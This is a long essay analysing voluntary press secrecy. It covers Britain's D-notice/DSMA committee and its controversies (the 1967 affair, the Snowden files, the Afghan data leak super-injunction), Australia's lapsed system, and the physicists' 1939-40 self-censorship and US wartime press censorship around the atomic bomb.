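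This case may be the most instructive, although it would not appear in any compliance rate. A go-between can protect only what officials are willing to describe to him. The department also seems not to have known that its secret was already on the internet, which it might have learned by talking to the producers earlier. Dodds later briefed its staff on how to use the system.

The opposite mistake is to keep asking for silence after a secret is out. Klarenberg and Evans quote minutes from April 2023 about a journalist who agreed not to report that a British army unit was about to deploy overseas. The journalist had objected that people in the destination country already knew about the British presence and that open-source evidence proved it. The minutes record that commercial satellite pictures, photographs and tracking data now give everyone information that only national intelligence services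 used to have. There may still have been a case for withholding the timing. But if the journalist was right, the people left uninformed were mainly British readers.

### Social media

The notices depend on having an editor to call. When a user posts a soldier's address on social media, no newsroom decides whether to publish it, and the platform company says it doesn't edit what people post. Dodds told Computer Weekly that he found this argument a little disingenuous. He had talked to several social media companies, which listened politely, but the idea never reached more senior staff. Decentralised networks such as Mastodon are harder still, because they have no head office and he would have to contact each server's operator separately.

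The committee's 2015 review proposed bringing representatives of digital media into the system, and its membership now includes people with digital expertise. It has had much less success with the platforms. The DSMA Committee still says it is "unclear" whether British internet service providers count as publishers. Dodds told the Australians that the technology companies would prefer to make a deal with the British government. In 2024, according to Klarenberg and Evans, he told Politico that these companies "won't have anything to do with us" but that state regulation of the internet might create some leverage. Newspapers joined in 1912 without that kind of pressure, so a platform that joined because of it would not be volunteering in the same sense.

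## Why do editors accept such a system, and when do they stop?

An editor with a leaked document may not know which parts of it could get someone killed, and asking the government can be risky. Peter Greste, a former journalist who wants Australia to have an advisory committee like Britain's, says in Declassified Australia's *Revealed* that Australian reporters can face at least five years in prison just for having certain documents, even if they never asked for them. A reporter who calls the police or an intelligence agency to ask what a document means could set off an investigation. The British committee's secretary has the clearance to answer and, according to Greste, is not allowed to pass the question to the police or the military unless the journalist agrees.

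Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, told the same outlet that any editor holding a large set of intelligence files would feel a duty to behave responsibly. Such files can contain agents' names and details of legitimate spying. He called advice from the committee "the least worst option". An editor can hold this unenthusiastic view of the system and still use it.

### Grounds for trust and distrust

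The best argument for the system's legitimacy is that the press can veto new notices and each editor has the final say on what to publish. The notices are also limited to five subjects, and the published minutes let outsiders see some of what the two sides say at their meetings.

Media members also use these meetings to challenge officials. In November 2025, according to the DSMA Committee's minutes, they objected to a bill that would presume anonymity for police firearms officers. They argued that officers with the power to kill should be publicly accountable and that judges could already grant anonymity where a life was at risk. They also complained that the home secretary had not replied to them, and the Home Office's representative promised to find out why. The minutes are a partial record, though, because the committee approves them itself and usually leaves out the official side's update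 on military operations.

Much of the case against the system comes from papers that Declassified Australia obtained on Dodds's 2022 briefing to Australian officials. The secretary works in the Ministry of Defence's building with a ministry email address, and according to the papers, the ministry's press office sees him as a "brother-in-arms". He also leaves editors to weigh the public interest.

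The rules on confidentiality are weaker than an editor might expect. Dodds told the Australians that the secretary could make an exception to confidentiality if the credibility of the secretary and the system was at stake. He said the threshold was "in the mind of the duty adviser" and that "no governance documents exist". The Australian Federal Police also asked whether a journalist could use committee advice that found no risk to national security as a defence under the Official Secrets Act. Dodds said there was "no legal basis" for this.

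Some of the committee's letters also read more like orders than advice, even though editors are free to ignore them. In October 2023, a day after news broke that SAS soldiers had gone to British bases in Cyprus, the secretary wrote to editors that printing such information "contravenes the DSMA notice code" and that they should not publish claims about the deployment without first seeking advice. The journalist Matt Kennard later published the letter.

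The committee has reasonable replies to some of these criticisms. It points out that the government pays because it remains responsible for the security matters on which the committee advises, and the press itself asked for a government secretary in 1945. The secretary's silence on the public interest is also defensible, because if he weighed a story's importance against its danger, he would be doing the editor's job, and his advice would start to look like a verdict on whether the story deserved to run.

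Dodds said that the government and the police accept the arrangement and that he does not have to give them or the courts evidence from his talks with journalists. That is somewhat reassuring, but he might still choose to. A written threshold for when he would do so would be easy to provide and would help editors decide how much to tell him. Legal protection is harder to provide. If the secretary's approval shielded a newspaper from prosecution, publishing without it would become much riskier, and the voluntary check could become something like a licence.

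### The 1967 D-notice affair

On 21 February 1967 Chapman Pincher wrote in the *Daily Express* that the Post Office and commercial cable companies were regularly making thousands of private cables and telegrams available to the security authorities. That afternoon the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told the House of Commons that the story was sensationalised and inaccurate. He accused the newspaper of "a clear breach of two D-notices" after repeated warnings.

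Pincher answered in the next morning's paper. The committee's secretary, Colonel Lohan, had heard Wilson's accusation and confirmed to Pincher that the two notices did not apply to the story. Lohan had nevertheless urged Pincher not to run it. This allowed damaging confusion, because a minister could present a personal plea from the secretary as a warning under the notices. That risk helps explain why it mattered that the secretary in 2024 stuck to the wording of the notices when officials were worried about stories on Russian hacking.

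Wilson repeated the charge in a prepared statement on 23 February and said that Lohan had told the *Express* it was in breach. Edward Heath, the leader of the opposition, pointed out that the prime minister and the newspaper disagreed about what Lohan had said, and asked for an inquiry by Privy Counsellors, senior public figures who can see secret material. Wilson replied that the *Daily Mail* had not published a similar story. He was using one newspaper's silence as evidence against another, which gave editors a new reason to be careful about cooperating.

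Wilson had also said that the D-notice committee was looking into the matter. Its press members had joined to agree on advice before publication and did not want to judge a rival afterwards. Late on 24 February Lee Howard, the editor of the *Daily Mirror*, resigned from the committee, saying that asking its members to decide whether a story should have been censored was a "gross abuse". Wilson then agreed to the inquiry.

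The inquiry found against the government. The government outraged the press by refusing to accept the inquiry's findings on the article, and Lohan resigned as secretary.

Editors had put up with secrecy for decades and were still willing to withhold military secrets after the affair, but they had less confidence in what the secretary told them. A reporter had checked with him, yet the prime minister told Parliament, where his words were protected from libel suits, that the newspaper had committed a breach. An independent inquiry then sided with the newspaper, but that did not settle the matter. Editors gain little from checking with the secretary if the government can later decide what a notice meant.

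The system survived. The standing notices the committee introduced in 1971 should have made it harder for a minister to claim later that a notice covered more than it did, since any editor could look up the wording.

### The *Guardian* and the Snowden files

In June 2013 the *Guardian* began publishing stories about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies, based on files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The newspaper did not consult the committee at first. According to the committee's minutes from that November, quoted by Petley, the editor feared that sharing the details of a story with the secretary "might potentially attract an injunction".

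The committee put this down to a misunderstanding of its rules, especially its promise of confidentiality. Its vice-chairman also thought that much of what the newspaper had printed embarrassed the government but posed no real danger to national security. When MPs questioned Rusbridger in December, he said that the committee had raised no concerns about the published material.

The government was more hostile. Rusbridger recalled in *Revealed* that officials "made it clear" that they would try to stop publication if the newspaper did not cooperate. He never knew whether they meant to send police or seek an injunction. At the government's request, the newspaper eventually destroyed the computers in London that held the files, but it kept copies in its United States office and carried on publishing from there. Rusbridger said he had never understood the point of destroying the computers.

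On 28 October 2013 David Cameron, then prime minister, told Parliament that he did not want to have to use "injunctions, D notices or other, tougher measures", but warned that the government would find it hard not to act if newspapers showed no social responsibility. The committee's minutes cite the remark as an example of the government misunderstanding the system. The vice-chairman recommended offering the prime minister's office a briefing. He was also worried that officials were losing interest in the committee. Its chairman, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, had missed the last two meetings, and nobody had come from the Cabinet Office.

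Cameron's mistake may have done more harm than an ordinary slip. When the prime minister lists D-notices next to injunctions, a newspaper has good reason to think that calling the secretary is the first step towards a court order. The committee could correct the *Guardian*'s reading of its rules, but it could not control what ministers did.

According to Rusbridger, the *Guardian* returned to the system voluntarily, contacting the committee's secretary about the Snowden material. He still preferred the American practice, in which the newspaper went directly to the agency concerned. A case officer would go through the documents with the journalists and might point out an agent's name on a particular page. The journalists sometimes took the advice, but not always. In Britain, journalists usually dealt with a senior military officer who was not an expert on the subject.

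Britain's go-between may know less about the work than the people who did it. An editor who fears an injunction might accept that to keep some distance from the agency that wants the story stopped.

### The 2015 review

Two years after the first Snowden stories, an independent review examined the system. The DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?* summarises its advice (DPBAC was the committee's previous name). The review recommended keeping the system's purpose, but adding digital media to the committee, bringing in the intelligence agencies, promoting the system more actively to journalists and officials, and making the secretariat more accountable. It also recommended that the Ministry of Defence share the costs more fairly with the Home Office and the Foreign Office. Once these changes were in place, it advised the government to consider moving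 responsibility for the system to the National Security Council in the Cabinet Office.

The government accepted most of this in full or in part but rejected an independent chair, which it thought might turn an advisory committee into an arbitration body. That concern has some basis, because the committee nearly broke apart in 1967 when Wilson expected it to judge a newspaper. If a chair could rule on disputes, an editor who lost might find it hard to keep treating the advice as optional.

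But an independent chair would not need to be an arbitrator. The committee could appoint someone from outside government to run its meetings and state in its rules that the chair cannot decide whether an editor was right. The present chair is an official from the Ministry of Defence, which makes many of the requests that the committee is supposed to keep within limits. The government's objection to an arbitrator doesn't really explain why the chair should come from the ministry.

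### The Afghan data leak

In February 2022 someone at the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside government, thinking it covered about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many of the applicants had worked with British forces. According to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs* (2026), the file held detailed personal information on more than 18,500 applications. Nobody in the ministry noticed the leak until August 2023, when part of the file appeared on Facebook. If the Taliban found the list, they could use it to hunt people down.

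David Williams of the *Daily Mail* heard about the leak from a former Afghan interpreter and took it to the ministry's press office on 17 August. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he said that the press office confirmed the main facts and told him it could not stop the newspaper from using them, but asked him to remember that lives might be at risk. Williams and his editors agreed to hold the story.

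The D-notice committee called him only after that. Over about four days, Williams argued to its advisers that a notice might not be suitable, because civilians and foreign nationals in another country already knew about the leak and it would be hard to contain. The committee issued no notice. The *Mail* would stay silent, and the ministry would tell Williams if other journalists started asking, so that his editors could reconsider.

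The DSMA Committee's minutes for November 2025 list this among its examples of the system working. They record that "the journalist at the time" took its advice not to publish, but don't name the journalist. If it was Williams, he had decided to hold the story before the advice arrived. The committee could still fairly say he complied, but his silence would be weak evidence of its influence.

Brooker (2025) reports in *Afghan data breach super injunction ‘deeply disturbing’ for press freedom* that a second journalist, Lewis Goodall of the podcast *The News Agents*, contacted the ministry on 22 August. Goodall's employer, Global, also agreed not to publish. The government went to court even though both media organisations known to have the story were cooperating.

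Ben Wallace, the defence secretary at the time, gave his account in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Officials had considered three options: no injunction, a D-notice or an injunction. Wallace chose an injunction with a time limit and told officials, "we are not going to cover up our mistakes". He also told MPs that a minister could ring a journalist and ask them to hold off, because most journalists don't want to put people at risk. The ministry had asked the journalists in this case and they had agreed, but it still wanted a court order.

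Chamberlain (2025), the High Court judge who took over the case, gave the reason in *MOD v Persons Unknown*, a judgment he wrote in private in November 2023. The government feared that other outlets might get the story, and it wanted to be able to serve an injunction on them immediately. This was a reasonable worry, since the voluntary system works best when the secretary knows whom to call. The promises of two companies did not bind a third, and reporters at *The Times* and *The Independent* did later learn of the leak.

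The government had asked for an ordinary injunction, but on 1 September 2023 another judge, Robin Knowles, granted a super-injunction, which also forbade anyone from revealing that the order existed. It applied to everyone who had notice of it. Chamberlain wrote that, as far as the court knew, no court had granted a super-injunction against the whole world before.

The editors' cooperation left the court with nobody to argue against the injunction. Normally the newspaper that wants to publish does this, but Associated Newspapers, which owns the *Mail*, and Global had agreed to stay silent and so had no interest in opposing it. Chamberlain had to ask the attorney general to appoint an independent lawyer to argue the other side. He was concerned that the secrecy could stop people named on the list from protecting themselves and keep the press from reporting matters important to government policy.

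A super-injunction also took away the editors' freedom to change their minds. Williams said he first understood that the secrecy would last three or four months, but it lasted almost two years. In that time, reporters who knew about the injunction learned in court that ministers were discussing a secret relocation scheme that could cost £7 billion. Williams then thought it was "time to break glass" and tell the public. His editors could have done so under the original agreement, but under the injunction they could have gone to prison for it.

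Three other journalists described those months at an earlier session of the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Sam Greenhill of the *Mail* thought secrecy had been right at the start, when a huge number of lives were at risk and officials knew little about the leak. He thought it should have ended in May 2024, when Chamberlain decided to lift the order, but the government appealed and won. Larisa Brown of *The Times* had been talking to Afghans who might be on the list, and could not warn them to move house or change their phone numbers. She wondered whether the Taliban might have missed a single newspaper story in August 2023, though she said she did not know.

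In 2025 a review for the government concluded that the leaked list was unlikely to tell the Taliban much that would change whom they targeted. Chamberlain lifted the super-injunction on 15 July 2025 (High Court, *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others*, 2025). He thought it remarkable that nothing about the leak had appeared in the media in all that time. But this silence is weak evidence about whether editors would hold back voluntarily, because journalists who broke the order risked jail.

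The official chairing the DSMA Committee's November 2025 meeting said that ministers had gone to court because so many lives were at risk, and that the judge had chosen the super-injunction. Dodds stressed that his team had given its advice in the normal way and had taken no part in the later discussions or the court application. The available accounts support this. Williams had already told the ministry's press office what he knew, so the government did not need Dodds to break a confidence.

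That only partly answers the *Guardian*'s old fear. An editor's call to the secretary did not lead to this injunction, but it came shortly after a reporter put questions to the ministry. An editor who wants to avoid a court order might decide it is safer to call the secretary than the press office, or safest to call nobody until the story is out. If many editors chose to call nobody, the system would lose the early warning it depends on.

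The House of Commons Defence Committee published its report, *Shifting heaven and earth?*, on 30 July 2026. According to a summary by AfghanEvac, an American group that supports Afghan allies (*The UK Afghan data breach report*, 2026), the MPs thought a short period of secrecy may have been justified. They concluded that the secrecy lasted far too long and pushed aside normal scrutiny by Parliament, auditors and the public. They asked future governments to treat the case as an exception and to publish principles on when they may seek such an order, including regular reassessment and some way of telling Parliament. Such limits would probably help the voluntary system too, because editors could see when a request was likely to turn into an order.

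### How Australia's system lapsed

Australia had its own D-notices from 1952. They covered British nuclear tests in the country, Australian troop movements in the Korean War and the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, whose existence the government first acknowledged in a D-notice. The public did not learn about the committee behind the notices until 1967, and its membership stayed secret. When a committee is this secret, the press has little public evidence that its own representatives are keeping officials in check.

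Australia's committee did not meet after 1982, though nobody seems to have abolished the system. Many journalists ignored the notices, and by 1993–94 newspapers were unaware that the system existed. The British committee meets twice a year even when it has few cases, and Australia's experience suggests that these regular meetings matter. New editors have to learn that the notices exist, and they are unlikely to trust an adviser whom nobody in the newsroom has ever called.

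Official interest returned after two federal police raids in June 2019. One was on the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, over its reporting on alleged war crimes. The other was on the home of Annika Smethurst, a News Corp journalist who had reported on a plan for domestic spying. Two weeks later Mike Pezzullo, head of the Home Affairs department, texted an adviser close to the prime minister that the home affairs minister liked "a D-Notice type" approach. Pezzullo suggested using a parliamentary inquiry as "cover to stitch together a deal", according to messages *The Age* reported in 2023.

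Australian officials contacted the British committee that year and met its secretary in December 2021 and May 2022. According to a June 2022 email released by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, the contacts were meant to inform work to "stand-up a similar role" in Australia. The Attorney-General's Department took over responsibility that month. In November, Dodds gave his online briefing, to which the department had invited officials from seven departments and agencies.

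Several of the officials' questions at that briefing were about prosecuting journalists, including whether the committee helped the police to bring cases and whether it passed on what journalists had told it. A federal police official wrote afterwards that the British system worked because of a relationship with the media "built over decades". Australia would have been trying to build such a relationship soon after police had raided a newsroom.

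Greste and a colleague took up the idea in 2024 and met Dodds in London. Greste thinks Australia's harsh secrecy laws make an adviser more necessary, because reporters have nobody safe to ask. Dodds was encouraged that people were discussing the idea, but he thought the same laws left "little space in which a voluntary system could operate effectively", especially after trust between the government and the press had broken down. His doubts seem better founded, since an adviser like him could explain a document to a reporter but could not protect the reporter from prosecution for having it.

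## Did voluntary silence keep the atomic bomb secret?

The head of American press censorship called the atomic bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Most Americans had never heard of the bomb before August 1945, and there is little sign that Germany or Japan knew how far the work had gone. The Soviet government, however, knew a great deal. Classification and luck helped protect the secret, and so did people who kept quiet because they were asked to. American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission before the United States entered the war, and American editors later agreed to avoid the subject.

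### Szilard's proposal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, started worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He realised that if a neutron could make a nucleus give off two more particles, and each of those could do the same to another nucleus, the resulting chain reaction would release enormous energy. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

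In January 1939 Szilard, by then unemployed in New York, heard that scientists in Germany had split uranium with neutrons. A chain reaction now depended on whether each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely. When Szilard suggested keeping fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

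On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research group in Paris. Szilard explained that fission might make bombs possible and that he might send a cable in a few weeks asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

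The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea, but he was outnumbered two to one and said that in a democracy he would accept the wish of the majority. He asked the journal to hold the papers.

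When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. The Columbia estimate was about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Szilard also thought Joliot would eventually have to join the silence, because the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs.

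Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled Paris on 31 March with a detailed plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing until it was clear that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that important results could stay secret from military experts, but agreed to go along. A group in Washington that had also detected neutrons from uranium promised to withhold future papers. The organisers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

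### Why Joliot published

Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but had come too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless kind of neutron, emitted seconds after fission, and that the group had since agreed to cooperate. The same day, Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

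The misunderstanding was partly the news service's fault, since it had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one. The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), gives a related reason for the refusal, a letter that the *Physical Review* published because it had been submitted before all the Americans had joined. In either version, Joliot could reasonably think that the Americans were publishing while asking him to stop.

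Joliot and his colleagues later recalled other reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team needed money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if someone else published first. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. They also expected copies of private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A bomb seemed very distant to them because physicists then thought it would need tons of natural uranium.

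Joliot's refusal ended the agreement within days. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, did not know how many others had agreed and concluded that secrecy was hopeless. The Columbia group told the *Physical Review* to print its papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Two groups of German scientists wrote to their authorities, and the news may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to seek official support.

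Weart thinks the pact came very close to working, though it looks hopeless in retrospect. The French believed that scientists everywhere were racing them to count fission neutrons, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, so only two groups had to be persuaded. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Fermi was a poor candidate because he thought the idea was wrong.

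The effect of a successful pact is harder to judge. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe the possibility of a far more powerful bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Silence could have kept a measurement out of print (a data hazard, in Bostrom's terms), but the idea was already in the newspapers. Any laboratory with a strong radioactive source and enough interest could eventually have made the same measurement. The pact might have delayed official research in Germany, and probably in Britain as well.

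### Breit's committee

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld papers on anything of possible military interest, but Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back a paper in which he found a strong possibility that a nuclear reactor would work. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that silence does more harm to the careers of physicists who are not yet established, and suggested that a fund compensate them.

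The US government had set up a uranium committee but did little about secrecy. At the committee's April meeting, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Two results that spring made the problem more urgent. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep it secret. Then Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay the paper after Szilard hinted at an official move to withhold such work.

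Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, observed the first step in the process Turner had predicted but did not notice its connection with fission. The *Physical Review* published their observation on 15 June, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a censorship committee to make silence routine. He made the proposal to a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates it to April 1940. The council set up a general Reference Committee for all fields of possible military interest, with Breit in charge of its uranium subcommittee. In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled naming his group after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and leaving Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

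A journal editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually mailed it to the other members, who advised whether to publish it, and he told the editor the result. The committee cleared harmless papers and restricted sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This formally protected the authors' priority, but they had to wait for the credit. In 1945 Smyth still only hoped that at least parts of the papers could appear.

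Smyth congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation". No British editor has complied as fully, but the committee did not have to sustain this cooperation for long. War work soon absorbed most of the physicists, and the number of papers reaching Breit fell almost to zero. By then, most of the people who might have tested the voluntary system were working under government secrecy rules.

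Breit also had advantages Szilard lacked. He belonged to a respected national body, needed only American journals to cooperate, and made his request as the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### What Germany and the Soviet Union learned

The measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons was probably the most valuable result the physicists withheld. The reactors they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Carbon is plentiful, but it works only if it absorbs hardly any neutrons. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many. According to Weart, they then abandoned carbon for deuterium, the rare form of hydrogen in heavy water, and never got enough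 of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Silence may have helped, but the benefit depended on the Germans measuring carbon incorrectly. If they had measured it correctly, American silence would have gained a few months at most. The silence also misled allied scientists. French scientists who had escaped to England favoured deuterium, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice.

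Plutonium was easier to rediscover. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had never seen Turner's withheld paper, suggested that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element usable as an explosive.

In the Soviet Union, the silence itself aroused suspicion. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for reactions to this discovery and found none. The leading American and British physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on fission altogether, and he inferred that they were now working on it in secret. That April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort to build a bomb.

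Flerov's letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet agents in Britain had been reporting on bomb research since 1941. But he had worked out from a library what Breit's committee was trying to hide. An outsider can't learn much from one missing paper, but can easily notice when a whole field goes quiet within two years of a famous discovery. The committee couldn't hide that silence by clearing innocuous papers, because the scientists who usually wrote them had gone into war work.

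### A censor who could only ask

President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, twelve days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and put Byron Price, formerly executive news editor of the Associated Press, in charge. The office had compulsory powers over letters, cables and telephone calls crossing the country's borders, and anyone who evaded that censorship risked ten years in prison. Its staff reached 14,462 in February 1943, according to McDaniel's *The war on words* (1972). Inside the country, Price could only make requests. McDaniel counts more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weekly or semi-weekly ones and 925 radio stations that Price had to persuade.

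On 15 January 1942 Price issued a short Code of Wartime Practices for the press and another for broadcasters. He asked editors not to cover subjects such as troop movements, war production and the president's travels unless an "appropriate authority" had released the information. Editors could call the office at any hour for advice. The codes resembled the British notices but covered many more subjects, including the weather, so radio announcers could not say that rain had stopped a baseball game.

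The government also had legal powers over the press. The Espionage Act applied to newspapers, although *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) notes that it was almost never used to prosecute the press. The attorney general told Price that he could take control of every commercial radio station, but Price declined. According to EBSCO, the government used the Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act against about thirty publications. The best known was *Social Justice*, the magazine of the radio priest Charles Coughlin.

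In 1943 the *Los Angeles Times*, angry that none of its reporters had a place on the president's train, threatened to reveal his trip and asked what the penalty would be. Nathaniel Howard, who ran the Press Division, replied that the office would "sock the *Times* with everything we had". Sweeney, in *Secrets of Victory*, doubts that the office could have done much beyond criticizing the newspaper publicly and warning it about the Espionage Act. The newspaper backed down anyway. Editors knew that if voluntary censorship failed, the government might make it compulsory.

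Sweeney studied the office's records and found that no print journalist and only one radio journalist had deliberately broken the code after seeing and understanding it. Sweeney attributes the thousands of other violations to people who had not received, read or understood the code. So almost everyone who understood the request followed it, but this doesn't show how many people understood it. An editor caught breaking the code also had a reason to claim ignorance.

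Officials sometimes abused this cooperation. In late 1943 Price complained of "volunteer firemen" elsewhere in government who were suppressing news without authority. *Time* cited a federal agency that had held up a *Tulsa Tribune* story on coal mining for five months. Roosevelt used the code to keep his frequent weekends at home out of the news, and Price privately thought the president had greatly abused the press's goodwill.

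The restrictions could have military value. From late 1944 Japan launched bomb-carrying balloons across the Pacific, and because the American press did not report where they landed, Japanese commanders couldn't tell whether they were working. The silence also left the public poorly informed about the danger. In 1945 a balloon bomb killed six people in Oregon. The army had been warning people by word of mouth, which had produced wild rumours, and Price had to press the military to let newspapers print a general warning.

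### The request of 28 June 1943

The army did not tell Price's office about the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the bomb, until March 1943. It wanted a complete press blackout. Howard thought this was impossible, because newspapers near the construction sites in Tennessee and Washington State were getting much of their information from public records. He suggested a confidential letter reminding editors in those two states of the existing rule on secret weapons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, read a draft and objected that it revealed far too much.

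They argued until June, when Howard and army intelligence agreed to send the letter nationwide so that it would not point to any particular place. General George Strong, the head of army intelligence, whistled when he heard how many people would see it. He suggested hiding uranium among other elements, and the final list included ytterbium, hafnium and rhenium.

On 28 June, Price asked editors and broadcasters to publish nothing about war experiments involving "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting", or about the military use of radioactive materials, heavy water or cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles).

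Decoy terms such as rhenium would not have distracted a physicist who saw atomic fission and heavy water in a letter about secret weapons. As Wellerstein points out, making it clear that there is a secret to keep gives part of it away. Groves therefore had good reason to worry, especially since the letter went to thousands of people with no security clearance.

Most recipients were not physicists, though. A trade magazine reported after the war that the note had "sounded like Greek" to editors. The Associated Press asked what the note was meant to hide, and a censor admitted only that the army and navy were working on some of the things in it. Science writers had been discussing uranium and cyclotrons but stopped immediately. A foreign reader of the American press could have drawn Flerov's conclusion from that silence, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

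Sending no letter would also have been risky, because reporters would have kept covering uranium without knowing that it mattered. The request probably protected more information than it revealed. It worked partly because most editors didn't understand it, whereas specialists would understand a similar letter.

The wording also covered only military uses. That October the office's radio staff cleared a script by the Westinghouse Company about the peaceful benefits of atomic research. It described a five-storey atom smasher in Pittsburgh, which one of the press censors thought would make an excellent target for saboteurs. Groves was furious, and Price told his staff to be much more careful.

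The censors had already learned from radar that banning publicity could backfire. Earlier in 1943 the military had forbidden almost all publicity about radar, and journalists had concluded that anything so secret must be newsworthy. So when people in New Mexico saw the flash of the first bomb test in July 1945, the censors persuaded Groves's officers not to suppress witnesses' accounts. The army blamed an exploding ammunition dump. Local papers printed the accounts alongside that false explanation, and East Coast newspapers ignored the story.

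### What the press gave away

The often-cited figure of 1,500 leaks, which comes from the project's official history, is misleading. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) makes clear that the figure counts investigations. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship* (2018) describes most of the incidents as inadvertent. Many were careless talk that never reached a newspaper.

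Groves's office kept a separate list of published references to the project and related subjects, going back to before the war. Sweeney reports that 77 of them came after the June 1943 request. The office compiled the list during the war, so the final total was probably higher. Jack Lockhart, who had succeeded Howard, replied that there had been thousands of opportunities to mention the project in the same period. He had a point, but nobody counted how many journalists knew something and chose not to print it. The columnist Drew Pearson, for one, knew about the bomb many months before the first test and kept it to himself.

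Some of the leaks came from officials. A general in charge of the military draft in Tennessee announced that a plant there was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The Associated Press sent the story out before the censors heard about it. The general withdrew his consent, and most newspapers removed the item at considerable expense. In Minneapolis, the *Morning Tribune* printed an item on government controls over uranium and the "dreadful power" of atomic energy. Its managing editor and one of its Washington correspondents had worked in Price's Press Division. They thought a War Production Board report counted as an appropriate authority for the item, but their former colleagues disagreed.

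In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) ranks a *Cleveland Press* article of 13 March 1944 first. John Raper, a columnist, wrote it after a holiday in New Mexico, where he heard about a "forbidden city" with armed guards and more than 5,000 residents. He named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. He reported that workers made only part of each item before passing it on, and that people had heard tremendous explosions. He also repeated rumours about poison gas and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Raper never mentioned atoms, but Wellerstein thinks a spy could have learned enough from the article to want to investigate further.

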